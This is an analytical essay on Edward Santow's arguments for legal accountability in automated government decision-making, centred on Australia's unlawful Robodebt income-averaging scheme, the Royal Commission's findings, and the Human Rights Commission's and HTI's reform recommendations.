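# Edward Santow on accountability for automated government decisions and the Robodebt scheme

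## Santow, automated government decisions and the Robodebt scheme

Edward Santow is an Australian human rights lawyer. He argues that when a government uses a computer to make a decision about someone, the decision must be lawful, someone must be able to explain it, and the person affected must be able to challenge it, just as if an official had made it. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of a computer system to make all or part of a decision, and it includes systems that apply fixed rules as well as those that use machine learning. The Australian background to his argument is what became publicly known as Robodebt. From 2015 to 2020, the federal government used a fairly simple automated process to claim money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, and it had no legal right to much of what it claimed.

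Santow worked as a solicitor, lectured in law at the University of New South Wales and ran the Public Interest Advocacy Centre before he took public office, according to FWD50's conference biography, *Edward Santow*. He was Human Rights Commissioner from August 2016 to July 2021 (Law Society of NSW, 2021) and led the technology work of the Australian Human Rights Commission, the country's independent national human rights institution. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) sets out the results of that work. Santow is one of its six named authors, though the views are the Commission's. He moved to the University of Technology Sydney on 1 September 2021, as UTS (2021) had announced that July, and co-founded the Human Technology Institute (HTI) there. HTI's *Our team* page lists him in 2026 as Industry Professor and Director, Policy and Governance.

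### Administrative decisions and the ways to challenge them

An administrative decision is a decision that a government body makes about a person or organisation under a legal power, such as granting a pension, cancelling a visa or raising a debt. A private citizen may do anything the law does not forbid, but an official who wants to take money from someone needs an Act of Parliament that permits it, and the Act will usually set conditions. Some conditions leave room for the official's judgment, which lawyers call discretion. Others depend on facts. Whether someone received too much in benefits depends mostly on how much they earned and when, and an official with no evidence of those facts has no power to raise the debt, even if the suspicion is reasonable.

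Someone who thinks a federal decision is wrong can challenge it in several ways, which differ in who examines the decision and what that body can do about it.

| Route | Who looks | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Another officer of the same agency | Change the decision |
| Merits review | An independent tribunal | Consider the facts and the law afresh and replace the decision with its own |
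| Judicial review | A court | Decide whether the agency acted lawfully and, if it did not, set the decision aside, usually for the agency to decide again |
| Ombudsman | An independent investigator of complaints and of whole programs | Report and recommend, without power to overturn anything |

During Robodebt the tribunal was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced in October 2024. An AAT ruling settled the case in front of it but did not oblige the department to treat the next person the same way.

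### From tax records to a debt notice

People on the benefits at issue reported their income to Centrelink, the federal benefits service, every fortnight, while employers gave the tax office annual figures. Robodebt compared the two. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink and is now called Services Australia, started a manual version on 1 July 2015 and an online system on 11 July 2016. These dates, and much of what follows, come from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), which summarises the findings of the public inquiry into the scheme for officials.

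A data-matching program first compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had reported to Centrelink, and flagged any difference. Staff had once checked these flags by hand, but under the scheme the department stopped doing so and set out to clear a backlog of 860,000. The department then wrote to the person, pointing out the discrepancy and asking them to confirm or correct the figures, which could mean hunting for payslips from years before. If the person did not answer or could not supply the detail, the department divided their annual income evenly across fortnights and treated the result as what they had earned in each, a method known as income averaging. It then recalculated the benefit and demanded the difference as a debt.

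In their short 2021 account, Farthing and colleagues describe a discrepancy as leading straight to an automatic debt notice, which simplifies the process a little. About 80 per cent of the first letters sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt, and under a later version of the scheme the share was nearer half. But a process that relied on replies was bound to produce debts by default, and the department had reason to know this. In a pilot with 2,600 recipients in mid-2015, about 60 per cent did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than was assumed in the budget planning. By Christmas 2016 more than 20,000 notifications were going out each week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

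What averaging does is easiest to see with numbers. The following ones are illustrative, and simpler than the real benefit rules. Suppose someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and earns nothing in the next 13, when Centrelink pays a benefit of $600 a fortnight. The person reports all of this correctly. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which over 26 fortnights averages $1,000. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100, the average implies that the benefit should have been lower in each fortnight by

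0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450,

and 13 × $450 makes a debt of $5,850. The person owes nothing.

Suppose instead that someone had no income and claimed no benefit in the first half of the year, then earned $2,000 a fortnight in the second half while drawing the benefit and hiding the wages. The tax record again shows $26,000. This person had no entitlement and owes 13 × $600, or $7,800, yet averaging again gives $5,850. An official who has only the annual total therefore cannot tell an honest person who owes nothing from a dishonest one who owes more than the calculated debt. Averaging is reliable for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but most people who move on and off benefits don't. The department's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand.

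That is also the legal problem, because entitlement under the Social Security Act 1991 depended on fortnightly income. Section 1068-G8 permitted a form of averaging, but only in specified circumstances, and the officials who relied on it when they designed the scheme had completely misunderstood its effect. Averaging could be lawful, for instance where the recipient confirmed a steady wage. Before 2015 staff seldom used it, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information. Robodebt treated the average alone as sufficient proof. It also wrongly put the burden of proof on recipients, since a person who fails to answer a letter has given no evidence about their income in any fortnight.

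Raymond Sun, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, correctly noted that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". He took the inquiry's key message to be that there should have been a human in the loop, which is harder to reconcile with the chronology. The 2015 version was manual, and from February 2017 a staff member had to take a step before any averaging went ahead. Automation increased the number of debts, but they were unlawful even with staff involved, because neither a person nor a computer can work out a fortnight's wages from an annual total.

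### How the scheme ended

In 2016 and 2017 the AAT set aside a number of the department's decisions that involved averaging, and on 8 March 2017 it held that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence for the calculation. The department did not appeal, but it carried on as before. Its national manager of appeals later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting that the decision was correct. Terry Carney, a law professor and AAT member who had ruled against the department, made the argument publicly in an April 2018 article, but the scheme continued.

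The courts were more of a threat, because a judgment would have been public and hard to confine to one person. Madeleine Masterton applied to the Federal Court for judicial review on 4 February 2019, and five days later the department recalculated her debt. Deanna Amato filed a similar case on 6 June. In both cases, the government took steps to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. Its own solicitors had written in a draft advice in March that Masterton had good prospects on that point. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion on 24 September 2019, and counsel then advised that there was no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. On 19 November the minister, Stuart Robert, announced that the department would stop raising debts on averaging alone. Later that month the government conceded Amato's case, and the court made orders by consent that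 her debt was not valid.

The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement of 2023, describes this as the Federal Court finding the scheme unlawful. Strictly, the orders dealt with one woman's debt, and both sides had agreed to them. But the reasoning applied to every debt based on the same kind of evidence, and the government acted accordingly. On 29 May 2020 Services Australia announced that it would refund all debts raised wholly or partly under the automated system. Farthing and colleagues put the total at $721 million, across 470,000 debts and 373,000 people. The scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

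A class action had begun on the day of Robert's announcement. In November 2020 the government settled it, agreeing to pay a further $112 million in compensation and to drop $398 million in debts that it had wrongly raised but not collected. Press reports valued the whole package, including refunds, at $1.2 billion, of which less than a tenth was compensation. In September 2025, after class members had gone back to court with evidence that the public inquiry had uncovered, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced a further payment of $475 million, subject to the court's approval.

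### The Royal Commission's findings

That inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It heard 115 witnesses, obtained more than 958,000 documents and reported on 7 July 2023. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". More unsettling is the report's account of how many people had been in a position to know this.

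In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts calculated by "smoothing" annual income might not be consistent with it. In February 2015 the Social Services Minister, Scott Morrison, was briefed that the proposal needed a change in the law. The version that went to a Cabinet committee the next month did not explicitly mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Holmes found that Morrison, later Prime Minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask how the legal difficulty had disappeared. Morrison rejected the adverse findings. Holmes also considered that Christian Porter, a later Social Services Minister, should have asked in early 2017 to see whatever legal advice the department held. Santow addressed the Final Report to Porter, who was then Attorney-General, in March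 2021.

According to the Attorney-General's Department, later warnings were not followed up either. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for advice on whether averaging was lawful, but the permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, had staff stop work on it. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft advice on the same question. The department paid the invoice but never had the advice finalised.

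The Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 and might have been able to stop it. Officials at Social Services first held back the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false assurance that Human Services had changed the process to address the concerns. The Ombudsman gave weight to the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. In 2019 a new head of Human Services pressed the Ombudsman to remove a section on legality from a follow-up report, and the Ombudsman did so.

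Every route in the table above was formally open, and people used them. Holmes concluded that individual recourse to review "could make no impression" on a systemic failure of this size. A person who won at the tribunal got rid of only one debt. To learn from that win, the department would have had to read the decision and act on it. Outsiders often could not read the decision, which is presumably why Holmes also recommended that the new tribunal publish significant first-instance social security decisions.

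The scheme did severe harm. Recipients described feeling like criminals. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and Holmes linked a third death to a discrepancy letter sent in 2017. Holmes was confident that there had been others, though Services Australia had no figures and reliable ones would be hard to gather. The department marked some files with "vulnerability indicators", meant to spare or help people at risk, but these were badly inadequate. The scheme also lost about $565 million. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion, but it saved an estimated $406 million and spent $971 million.

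A royal commission can find facts but cannot convict anyone or award damages. The Conversation's *Victims now know they were right about robodebt all along* quotes Holmes as writing that elements of misfeasance in public office "appear to exist". Misfeasance is a civil wrong that covers the deliberate misuse of official power. Holmes also referred individuals to other bodies in a sealed chapter. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) examined six of them. It found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials and no corrupt conduct by the other four, according to BTW Media.

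### What it recommended on automation

Chapter 17 of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) makes two recommendations on automated decision-making. Under Recommendation 17.1, the federal government should consider legislating for "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate". Where agencies automate, people affected by a decision should have "a clear path" to a review of it. Departments should disclose on their websites that they use automation, "explaining in plain language how the process works". The recommendation also states that "business rules and algorithms should be made available, to enable independent expert scrutiny". Business rules are the conditions that a system applies, such as an instruction to divide annual income by 26.

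Recommendation 17.2 is that the government should consider "establishing a body, or expanding an existing body" with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The audits would cover a system's technical side and its effects on people in terms of "fairness, the avoiding of bias, and client usability".

Both are recommendations to "consider", which is weaker than much of the rest of the list, and neither expressly requires an agency to establish its legal authority before automating. Holmes addressed that in chapter 15, on the Budget process, recommending that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, and that any legal advice on the point be given to Cabinet ministers with the proposal. Published business rules would have let an outside expert spot the averaging quickly, but the lawyers at Social Services had already spotted it in 2014.

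## The 2021 Final Report's recommendations for government decisions

Two years before Holmes reported, the Australian Human Rights Commission set out its approach to automated government in the *Human Rights and Technology Final Report*. Its premise was that an AI-informed decision "is first and foremost a decision", so cancelling a pension by computer requires the same legal authority as cancelling it by hand. The report defines an AI-informed decision as one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and in which AI, including plain automation, plays a material part.

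The Commission therefore preferred laws about outcomes to laws about technologies. AI has too many uses for one general set of rules to suit them all, and the term is too vague for precise drafting. A law that prescribes methods can also stifle innovation without benefiting the people affected. Parliament should instead require, for instance, that a certain kind of decision be procedurally fair, and let the agency work out how to make it so. The Commission made exceptions for especially dangerous uses and dealt separately with facial recognition in policing.

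Seven of its recommendations concern administrative decisions by the federal government.

| No. | What the Commission recommended | How |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A human rights impact assessment before an agency uses a system | New legislation |
| 3 | Notice to the affected person that AI was materially used, and of how to challenge the decision | New legislation |
| 4 | A public audit of all current and proposed systems | An expert body |
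| 5 | No decisions for which the decision maker can generate neither reasons nor a technical explanation | A limit on government, with no Act specified |
| 6 | The same right to reasons however the decision is made, plus a technical explanation on request | Amendments to existing Acts |
| 7 | Guidance on how to generate reasons | An expert body |
| 8 | Merits review of any AI-informed administrative decision | New legislation |

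For the audit and the guidance, the Commission had in mind an AI Safety Commissioner, a new office that it also proposed.

### Assessment, notice and audit

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a study, made before an agency adopts a system, of how the system would affect people's rights and whether it is lawful. Under Recommendation 2 the agency would consult the public, above all the people most likely to be affected, and apply four tests:

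- whether the system complies with Australia's international human rights obligations
- whether it would automate any discretion
- whether it provides for appropriate review by humans
- whether legislation authorises and governs it.

A Dutch case illustrates the kind of problem the human rights test can identify. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that an automated tool for detecting welfare fraud breached the right to private and family life. A UN expert had told the court that the authorities used the tool mainly in areas with many poor residents and would not disclose its indicators.

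Legal opinion was divided on automating discretionary decisions. Melissa Perry, a Federal Court judge, had warned in 2017 that governments seeking efficiency might replace discretions with fixed rules simply because computers can apply rules. Robert French, a former chief justice of the High Court, thought that a machine-learning system could exercise "a kind of discretionary function". The Commission did not propose a ban, but the agency would have to check whether it was about to automate a discretion and consult the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance, which advises that authority for fully automated decisions is beyond doubt only if legislation specifically provides for them.

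Robodebt would most clearly have failed the test of legal authority. But the agency would assess its own system, and officials who could write a Cabinet submission without explicitly mentioning income averaging could presumably have written a human rights impact assessment the same way. Public consultation is probably the better safeguard, because it would have shown welfare lawyers the method before the first letter went out. A few submissions to the Commission called consultation impractical because of the cost and time involved.

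The notice requirement also drew complaints about cost, and the Digital Industry Group warned of "notice fatigue" if people received only standard wording. The Commission responded by recommending that the notice tell people how to challenge the decision. It also had evidence that people wanted to be told. Essential Media polled 1,058 Australian adults for the Commission between 23 and 26 July 2020 about automated decisions by the federal government, and 85 per cent said being told about the automation was very or somewhat important. Similarly, 88 per cent said this of being given reasons, and 87 per cent said it of a right of appeal. These answers don't show whether people would accept the cost, but a survey of 2,866 adults for the privacy regulator that year did mention cost, and 82 per cent favoured a right to human review of AI decisions "even if this costs the organisation money".

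A person can challenge only the decision in their own case, whereas an audit can find systemic problems. Ng et al. (2020) argued in *Revitalising Public Law* that public law should be able to deal with these problems too. New Zealand had published a review of its departments' algorithms in 2018, but the Commission found that little was publicly known about Australia's. Microsoft objected that an audit would be a major undertaking and that the effort would be better spent on building officials' skills. The Commission still recommended an audit that would list the systems and cover testing and monitoring.

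### Reasons and technical explanations

A right to reasons is a legal right to be told why a decision was made and on what findings and evidence. Judge-made law in Australia gives no general right to reasons, so it has to come from a statute. *Public Law Essentials*, a guide by the law firm Clayton Utz, lists the main decisions that carry this right: those open to merits review by the federal tribunal, those open to judicial review under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, and those made under Acts that themselves require reasons.

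Section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 does not create a right to reasons, but it applies when another Act requires them in writing. The decision maker must then also state their findings on the facts that mattered and identify the material those findings are based on. This information helps the person affected judge whether to challenge the decision and allows a court to look for legal error. Having to write it down may also make the official think more carefully.

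The Commission cited Robodebt to show that reform was urgent. Yet section 25D as it stood would have exposed the income averaging if officials had followed it honestly. The reasons for a debt would have included a finding that the person earned, say, $1,000 every fortnight, and the only evidence for that finding would have been an annual total from the tax office. A recipient with no technical training could have seen that an annual total does not show what someone earned each fortnight. Robodebt is therefore a stronger argument for giving people ordinary reasons than for giving them technical ones.

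Decisions that rely on machine learning are harder to explain. For example, a system might score benefit claims for risk of fraud, and an officer might reject a high-scoring claim because the bank statements are inconsistent. The inconsistency may be real and may justify the rejection, but the score might have depended mostly on the claimant's postcode. A lay explanation could appear to satisfy section 25D and still leave out the real basis of the decision.

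Savulescu, Babic and Cohen describe this gap as one between motivating reasons, which actually move someone to act, and normative reasons, which justify the act. In their view, methods that explain an algorithm's output after the fact are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative reasons at most. Chatbots have made the problem worse because they can simulate reasoning. A contributor to AUSPUBLAW, an Australian public law blog, argues that in many cases a human should therefore have to give the reasons and respond to the affected person's arguments.

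The Commission's remedy, Recommendation 6, would amend section 25D so that "decision" expressly includes decisions made using automation and other forms of AI. Under the amendment, anyone with a right to reasons would also be entitled to a technical explanation of how the system reached its output, in a form that a person with relevant expertise could assess and validate. The decision maker would have to provide it within a reasonable time of a valid request.

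The Commission left the content open, but listed what an explanation might cover:

- the original data and how the system was trained on it
- the factors, or combinations of factors, that determined the result
- steps taken to reduce risk
- testing, evaluation and monitoring, before and after the system went into use.

The report also described three approaches to opaque models. An expert can build a simpler, transparent model that captures the logic of the opaque one, examine particular properties of the opaque model, or explain a single result. Savulescu and colleagues' criticism also applies to some of this work, because a simpler model may produce the same results through a different process. Records of the data and tests are easier to verify than these explanations.

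The Commission pointed to a precedent in consumer litigation against the travel site Trivago, in which four computer scientists gave evidence on how the company's algorithm produced its recommendations. The case shows that a court can work out how a commercial algorithm operates, but few people disputing a welfare debt could pay for four experts. The Commission noted a suggestion that the government provide neutral experts.

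Recommendation 5 rules out a decision only if the decision maker can produce neither reasons nor a technical explanation, so it would allow the use of a system that only a specialist could understand. Several submissions had warned that explaining the technical basis of a decision may do little to help the person affected.

In 2020, Santow and the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses published "Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence: A Right to Reasons" in the *Australian Law Journal*. The Commission relied on the article for the argument that AI can obscure the reasons for a decision and so frustrate a legal right to them. It also drew on a bolder argument about the Constitution. Section 75(v) guarantees judicial review of decisions by federal officers, which requires a court to be able to examine whether a decision was lawful. If nobody can establish how a system reached its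 result, the court may be unable to do this, and the decision might therefore be unconstitutional.

The argument is plausible but probably narrow. Australian courts have long reviewed decisions that came without reasons, so a lack of reasons can't be enough on its own. The argument can apply only when the basis of the decision cannot be recovered at all, even with the agency's documents and expert witnesses before the court. If the argument is right, though, it matters a great deal, because Parliament cannot override the Constitution by authorising the system in an Act.

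### Pintarich and the mental process

All of these rights apply only when a decision has been made. The leading case on whether a computer-generated document counts as a decision is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Tax Office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, then spoke to Pintarich by phone. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich was to pay the tax itself while the office considered whether to waive the interest. Pintarich recalled Celantano saying that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with", and asked for that in writing so he could show his bank.

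Celantano entered some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the result before it went out on 8 December. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The bank relied on the letter to lend Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. The office then told him he still owed the interest, and in May 2016 it agreed to waive only part of it. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and could not reverse that decision.

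All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt, but Pintarich still lost, two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive the interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

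Justice Kerr, in dissent, would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a faulty typed version without reading it, the Tax Office could not have denied that the letter was its own, and Kerr saw no reason to treat a template differently. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static", Kerr wrote, because computers now make some decisions without human thought. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare. By May 2024, the Tax Office had 43 AI models of its own in production, according to Perry (2025).

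If a decision requires a mental process, an agency might disown a favourable letter that nobody had thought about, and someone who received an unfavourable one might be told that there was nothing to review. In *Addressing disconnection*, Huggins (2021) identified this as one of several points where administrative law no longer fits automated practice. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal, and Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports that the Tax Office has adopted the majority's view.

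But the majority did not hold that automated output is beyond review. They had to decide whether the office had exercised one particular power, and they found the cases on reviewability of little help. They also accepted that the mental-process test might not suit every issue. They distinguished a Western Australian case about two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The court in that case held that granting one permit was also a reviewable decision to refuse the other, even if nobody had separately considered the refusal. A court could therefore follow *Pintarich* and still review an automated refusal of a benefit.

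The Commission's account of the case obscures this point. It presents the ruling as one about whether the letter was reviewable, and describes the letter as less favourable to Pintarich than the office's other communications, when it was far more favourable. The Commission's proposed amendment would not settle the matter either, because even if "decision" includes "decisions made using automation", an output that is not a decision in the first place still falls outside the definition. Section 495A of the Migration Act is better because it treats what an authorised computer program does as done by the minister.

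### Objections from the consultation

The sharpest disagreement was over opaque systems. In a December 2019 discussion paper, the Commission had proposed prohibiting AI-informed decisions without "reasonable explanations". Amazon Web Services, Telstra and the Australian Academy of Science objected that this could inhibit innovation. The Commission conceded that some forms of AI may be unable to generate reasons, but said that a government should still be able to explain its decisions and that nobody should assume the benefits of an opaque system outweigh its risks.

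That reply will not persuade someone who thinks an accurate black box serves the public better than an explainable system that makes more mistakes. The 2026 article *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* answers that objection on its own terms. It argues that people often work badly with a system they cannot understand, so even an accurate one can lead to worse final decisions, and that explanations also help people find out what to fix. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, however, contend that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, according to MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*. Their criticism only partly applies here, since Recommendation 6 extends an existing right to reasons and does not create a general one. Some decisions are also too simple to need much explaining, and AUSPUBLAW's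 *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed going through a red light.

Amazon Web Services and others also pointed out that technical details may be proprietary, confidential or personal. In 2015, for example, a New South Wales tribunal upheld a police refusal to release information about a risk assessment tool. Some submissions suggested a plain disclosure statement or an independent professional review instead. The Commission kept the individual right but did not prescribe the content, so an agency might be able to satisfy an expert without handing over source code. The Commission did not say what should happen if a supplier refuses to cooperate.

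The Commonwealth Bank, the Actuaries Institute and the New South Wales information and privacy regulator observed that human intervention can add errors. The Commission partly agreed. It acknowledged that a person who doesn't understand a system may give only the illusion of oversight, and it wanted reviewers with relevant expertise. It also put more weight on human review by an independent tribunal after a complaint than on having a human approve every output. The tribunal can at least correct an error that an official adds.

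The objection that the Final Report does least to answer came from the legal scholars Julia Powles and Will Bateman. They agreed with the substance of the proposals on explanation but thought them underdeveloped without clear remedies for breach. In 2019 the Commission had raised the possibility of presuming an AI-informed decision unlawful if the person responsible gives no reasonable explanation, though the agency could rebut the presumption. Amazon Web Services called this disproportionate, and it is not among the recommendations for government. Merits review would not make up for the lack of such remedies because, as with Robodebt, one person's win at the tribunal would not stop the agency from using the same system on everyone else.

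### Technological neutrality

Some of the Commission's recommendations do not fit its preference for regulating outcomes. The duties to assess, notify and provide merits review apply only if AI is involved, although the Commission had argued that the term "AI" is too imprecise for legislation. The Allens Hub, a technology law centre at the University of New South Wales, similarly criticised the term "AI-informed". It argued that the word "intelligence" doesn't clearly cover all automated or data-driven decisions, and that the need for protection comes from the methods used in decisions with serious effects.

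When Robodebt staff averaged incomes by hand in 2015, Recommendation 2 would arguably not have required an HRIA. It would have required one for the online system of 2016, although the legal defect was identical. A reasonable defence of this difference is that automation lets an agency repeat a mistake many thousands of times before anyone corrects it. The Commission also accepted, in its chapter on the private sector, that new rules may be justified where AI materially changes how decisions are made. The same defence applies to notice, since people can hardly ask how a system works if they don't know one was used.

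It works less well for merits review. Suppose an Act gives applicants no right to challenge the refusal of a certain licence in a tribunal. Under Recommendation 8, an applicant refused by a computer could generally go to the tribunal, but one refused by an official on the same facts could not. The Commission acknowledged that it was changing the law only for decisions made with AI, and it would have allowed rare exceptions, such as for national security. But if the refusal matters enough to deserve independent review, it matters just as much when an official makes it.

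## The lessons Santow draws from Robodebt

Santow's criticism of Robodebt goes back to his time as Human Rights Commissioner. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *The impact of changes to service delivery models*, a submission to a Senate inquiry that began in October 2019, used findings from his technology project to discuss the scheme's effects on human rights. In June 2021 he warned that the agency running the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability, could repeat some of Robodebt's mistakes with its planned new assessments, which used an algorithm. He said in ZDNet's *Human Rights Commission asks NDIS to remember robo-debt in automation push* that whenever government uses AI, "it must be fair, it must be accurate, and it must be accountable".

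He was blunter at a UTS webinar that September, after he had left office. Brookes reports in *Robodebt was technology ‘beta testing’ on most vulnerable citizens* that he said many governments had a record of "beta testing new technology on literally the most vulnerable citizens", and that Robodebt looked like another case. The comparison understates the department's failure, because a company releases a beta version to find and fix faults, whereas Human Services had evidence of the main fault before launch and carried on after the tribunal had confirmed it.

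Santow also said at the webinar that it might be unfair to claim back a debt even if the person legally owes it. He had in mind someone who may owe the government $100 because it overpaid them five or more years ago.

### The 2023 statement

The government responded to the Royal Commission in November 2023 and named Santow to a new advisory board on changes to the welfare system, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI welcomes the Albanese Government’s commitment to address significant policy failures*, an unsigned statement from 28 November 2023, gives three lessons under the headings of transparency, accountability, and human rights and human values.

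On transparency, HTI wanted agencies to tell people when they use AI to make decisions about them, and to give them enough information to challenge the result. The Robodebt letters did not explain the basis of the debt, so recipients could not judge whether it was wrong or unlawful. In this case, explaining the decision matters much more than disclosing the use of AI, because knowing that a computer had calculated the debt would have helped recipients very little.

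Accountability meant that digital services should comply with the law, agencies should monitor them continuously, and people should have clear means of redress. HTI said the scheme lasted so long because of internal and external failures of accountability and "the absence of oversight mechanisms". The last explanation is too simple, because the tribunal and the Ombudsman both existed. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), notes that Holmes also criticised the federal information commissioner's office, which regulates privacy and access to government documents.

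The lesson about human rights and values addresses the lack of care that the Royal Commission found. Parliament can require officials to consult people more easily than it can require them to care. HTI proposed that agencies study a technology's effects on people before introducing it, consult those people, and change the design accordingly.

### When government should not automate

Sarah Sacher and Santow, who work together at HTI, developed these ideas into 22 recommendations in *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (2025). They wrote this submission for the Attorney-General's Department, which was consulting on the ADM framework, a general federal law on government automation. They thought the department had concentrated on how to automate safely and had neglected when government should not automate at all.

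Much of the submission repeats the Commission's 2021 proposals, including notice to the affected person and a technical explanation on request.

| Subject | 2021 Final Report | 2025 submission |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | The agency assesses whether a system would automate any | A general prohibition, set out in law |
| Check before use | A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) | A mandatory assurance process with independent approval |
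| Merits review | For any AI-informed administrative decision | Government to assess whether the law must change to guarantee review where a human's decision would be reviewable |
| System errors | No separate recommendation | Protection for the people affected, and a duty to tell them |

The submission also covers some official actions that are not decisions, such as using a risk profile to open an investigation. This would matter in a scheme like Robodebt, where the first letter only asked for information.

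Under Recommendation 4, a system is inappropriate for government if it:

- has an unjustified impact on human rights
- is likely to be unlawful or to produce unlawful results
- automates or unduly influences discretion, except in exceptional circumstances
- makes decisions less accurate, in general or for particular groups
- cannot be guaranteed to apply the law consistently and foreseeably
- cannot produce both a plain-English and a technical explanation
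- is likely to do significant harm to liberal democracy or to public confidence in administration.

The human rights test draws on the Siracusa Principles, a 1984 UN document on when states may limit rights. A state must have a legitimate purpose for the limit, show with reasons and evidence that the limit will achieve that purpose, and check whether less restrictive means are reasonably available. Saving money or effort does not justify a limit on its own.

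Robodebt would have failed the tests of legality and accuracy. It could easily have passed the explanation test, because dividing a year's income by 26 is simple to explain. The list therefore works only if failing one test is enough to rule a system out, which is presumably what Sacher and Santow intended.

The recommendations are less consistent about explanations. Recommendation 4 requires a system to be able to give both reasons and a technical explanation, but Recommendation 8, which sets extra conditions for AI, requires "reasons or a technical explanation", although the text leading up to it uses "and". The "or" would let an agency again use a system that only a specialist can understand.

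The assurance process follows the AI Assessment Framework that New South Wales has used since March 2022. Agencies there assess a project's risks against set ethical principles and appoint officers responsible for different parts of the project. They must refer any system rated high risk to a committee of independent experts, who give feedback and recommend improvements. Sacher and Santow want the federal version to include independent approval as well. They would require agencies to get legal advice at key stages, keep a record of it, and consult the groups most likely to be affected.

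This improves on the 2021 proposal in one important way, because the agency would no longer be the only one assessing its own system. But the Commission wanted new legislation to require the HRIA, whereas Recommendation 7 calls the assurance process mandatory without specifying an Act that would require it.

### The rule against automating discretion

Recommendation 9 is that government generally should not use ADM for any discretionary part of a decision, or where it is likely to narrow an official's discretion. Sacher and Santow argue that discretion exists to prevent the unjust results that a rigid rule would sometimes produce, and that this requires a fresh look at the person's circumstances. Rule-based systems apply categories fixed in advance, and machine-learning systems rely on patterns in existing data. An official who receives the output may trust it too much or have little practical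 room to depart from it. Leaving discretion to a later review doesn't solve this, because the harm has happened by then and most people never ask for a review.

They allow some exceptions. For example, software may remind an official to consider special criteria that apply to an Aboriginal applicant, because this prompts the official to use discretion without narrowing it. It may also be reasonable to automate emergency payments after a disaster under narrow criteria that can be checked objectively, if the system favours approval and people can get a human review. The government should publish its human rights justification for any such exception.

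Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, applied the rule to a bill that expressly allowed the automation of discretionary NDIS decisions. They illustrated the distinction with an imaginary benefit. A computer can check eligibility as well as a person can if every citizen listed on a database is entitled to the benefit, but if it is for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, a person has to judge that risk. They would exempt from the rule only uses of discretion that clearly benefit the person affected.

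The weakest part of Sacher and Santow's argument is their claim about what AI can do. In 2025 they wrote that AI systems, however sophisticated, "are not capable of providing a fresh assessment" of a case. By May 2026 the claim had become that they are "rarely capable" of a nuanced one. A language model that reads someone's entire file does more than put them in a category, so a rule based on what machines cannot do may soon be out of date. Responsibility is a firmer basis for the rule, because Parliament gives a discretion to an official, who must then answer for how they use it.

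### Burden of proof, errors and review

Sacher and Santow wrote that Robodebt was unlawful because it shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to disprove debts without being told how the department had calculated them. This conflates the legal problem, the department's lack of evidence, with a practical one, that recipients could not see the calculation. A department could accept that it must prove a debt and still send out a figure that nobody can check. In their 2026 submission, Brennan and colleagues more carefully said that recipients had no practical ability to challenge a debt they could not understand.

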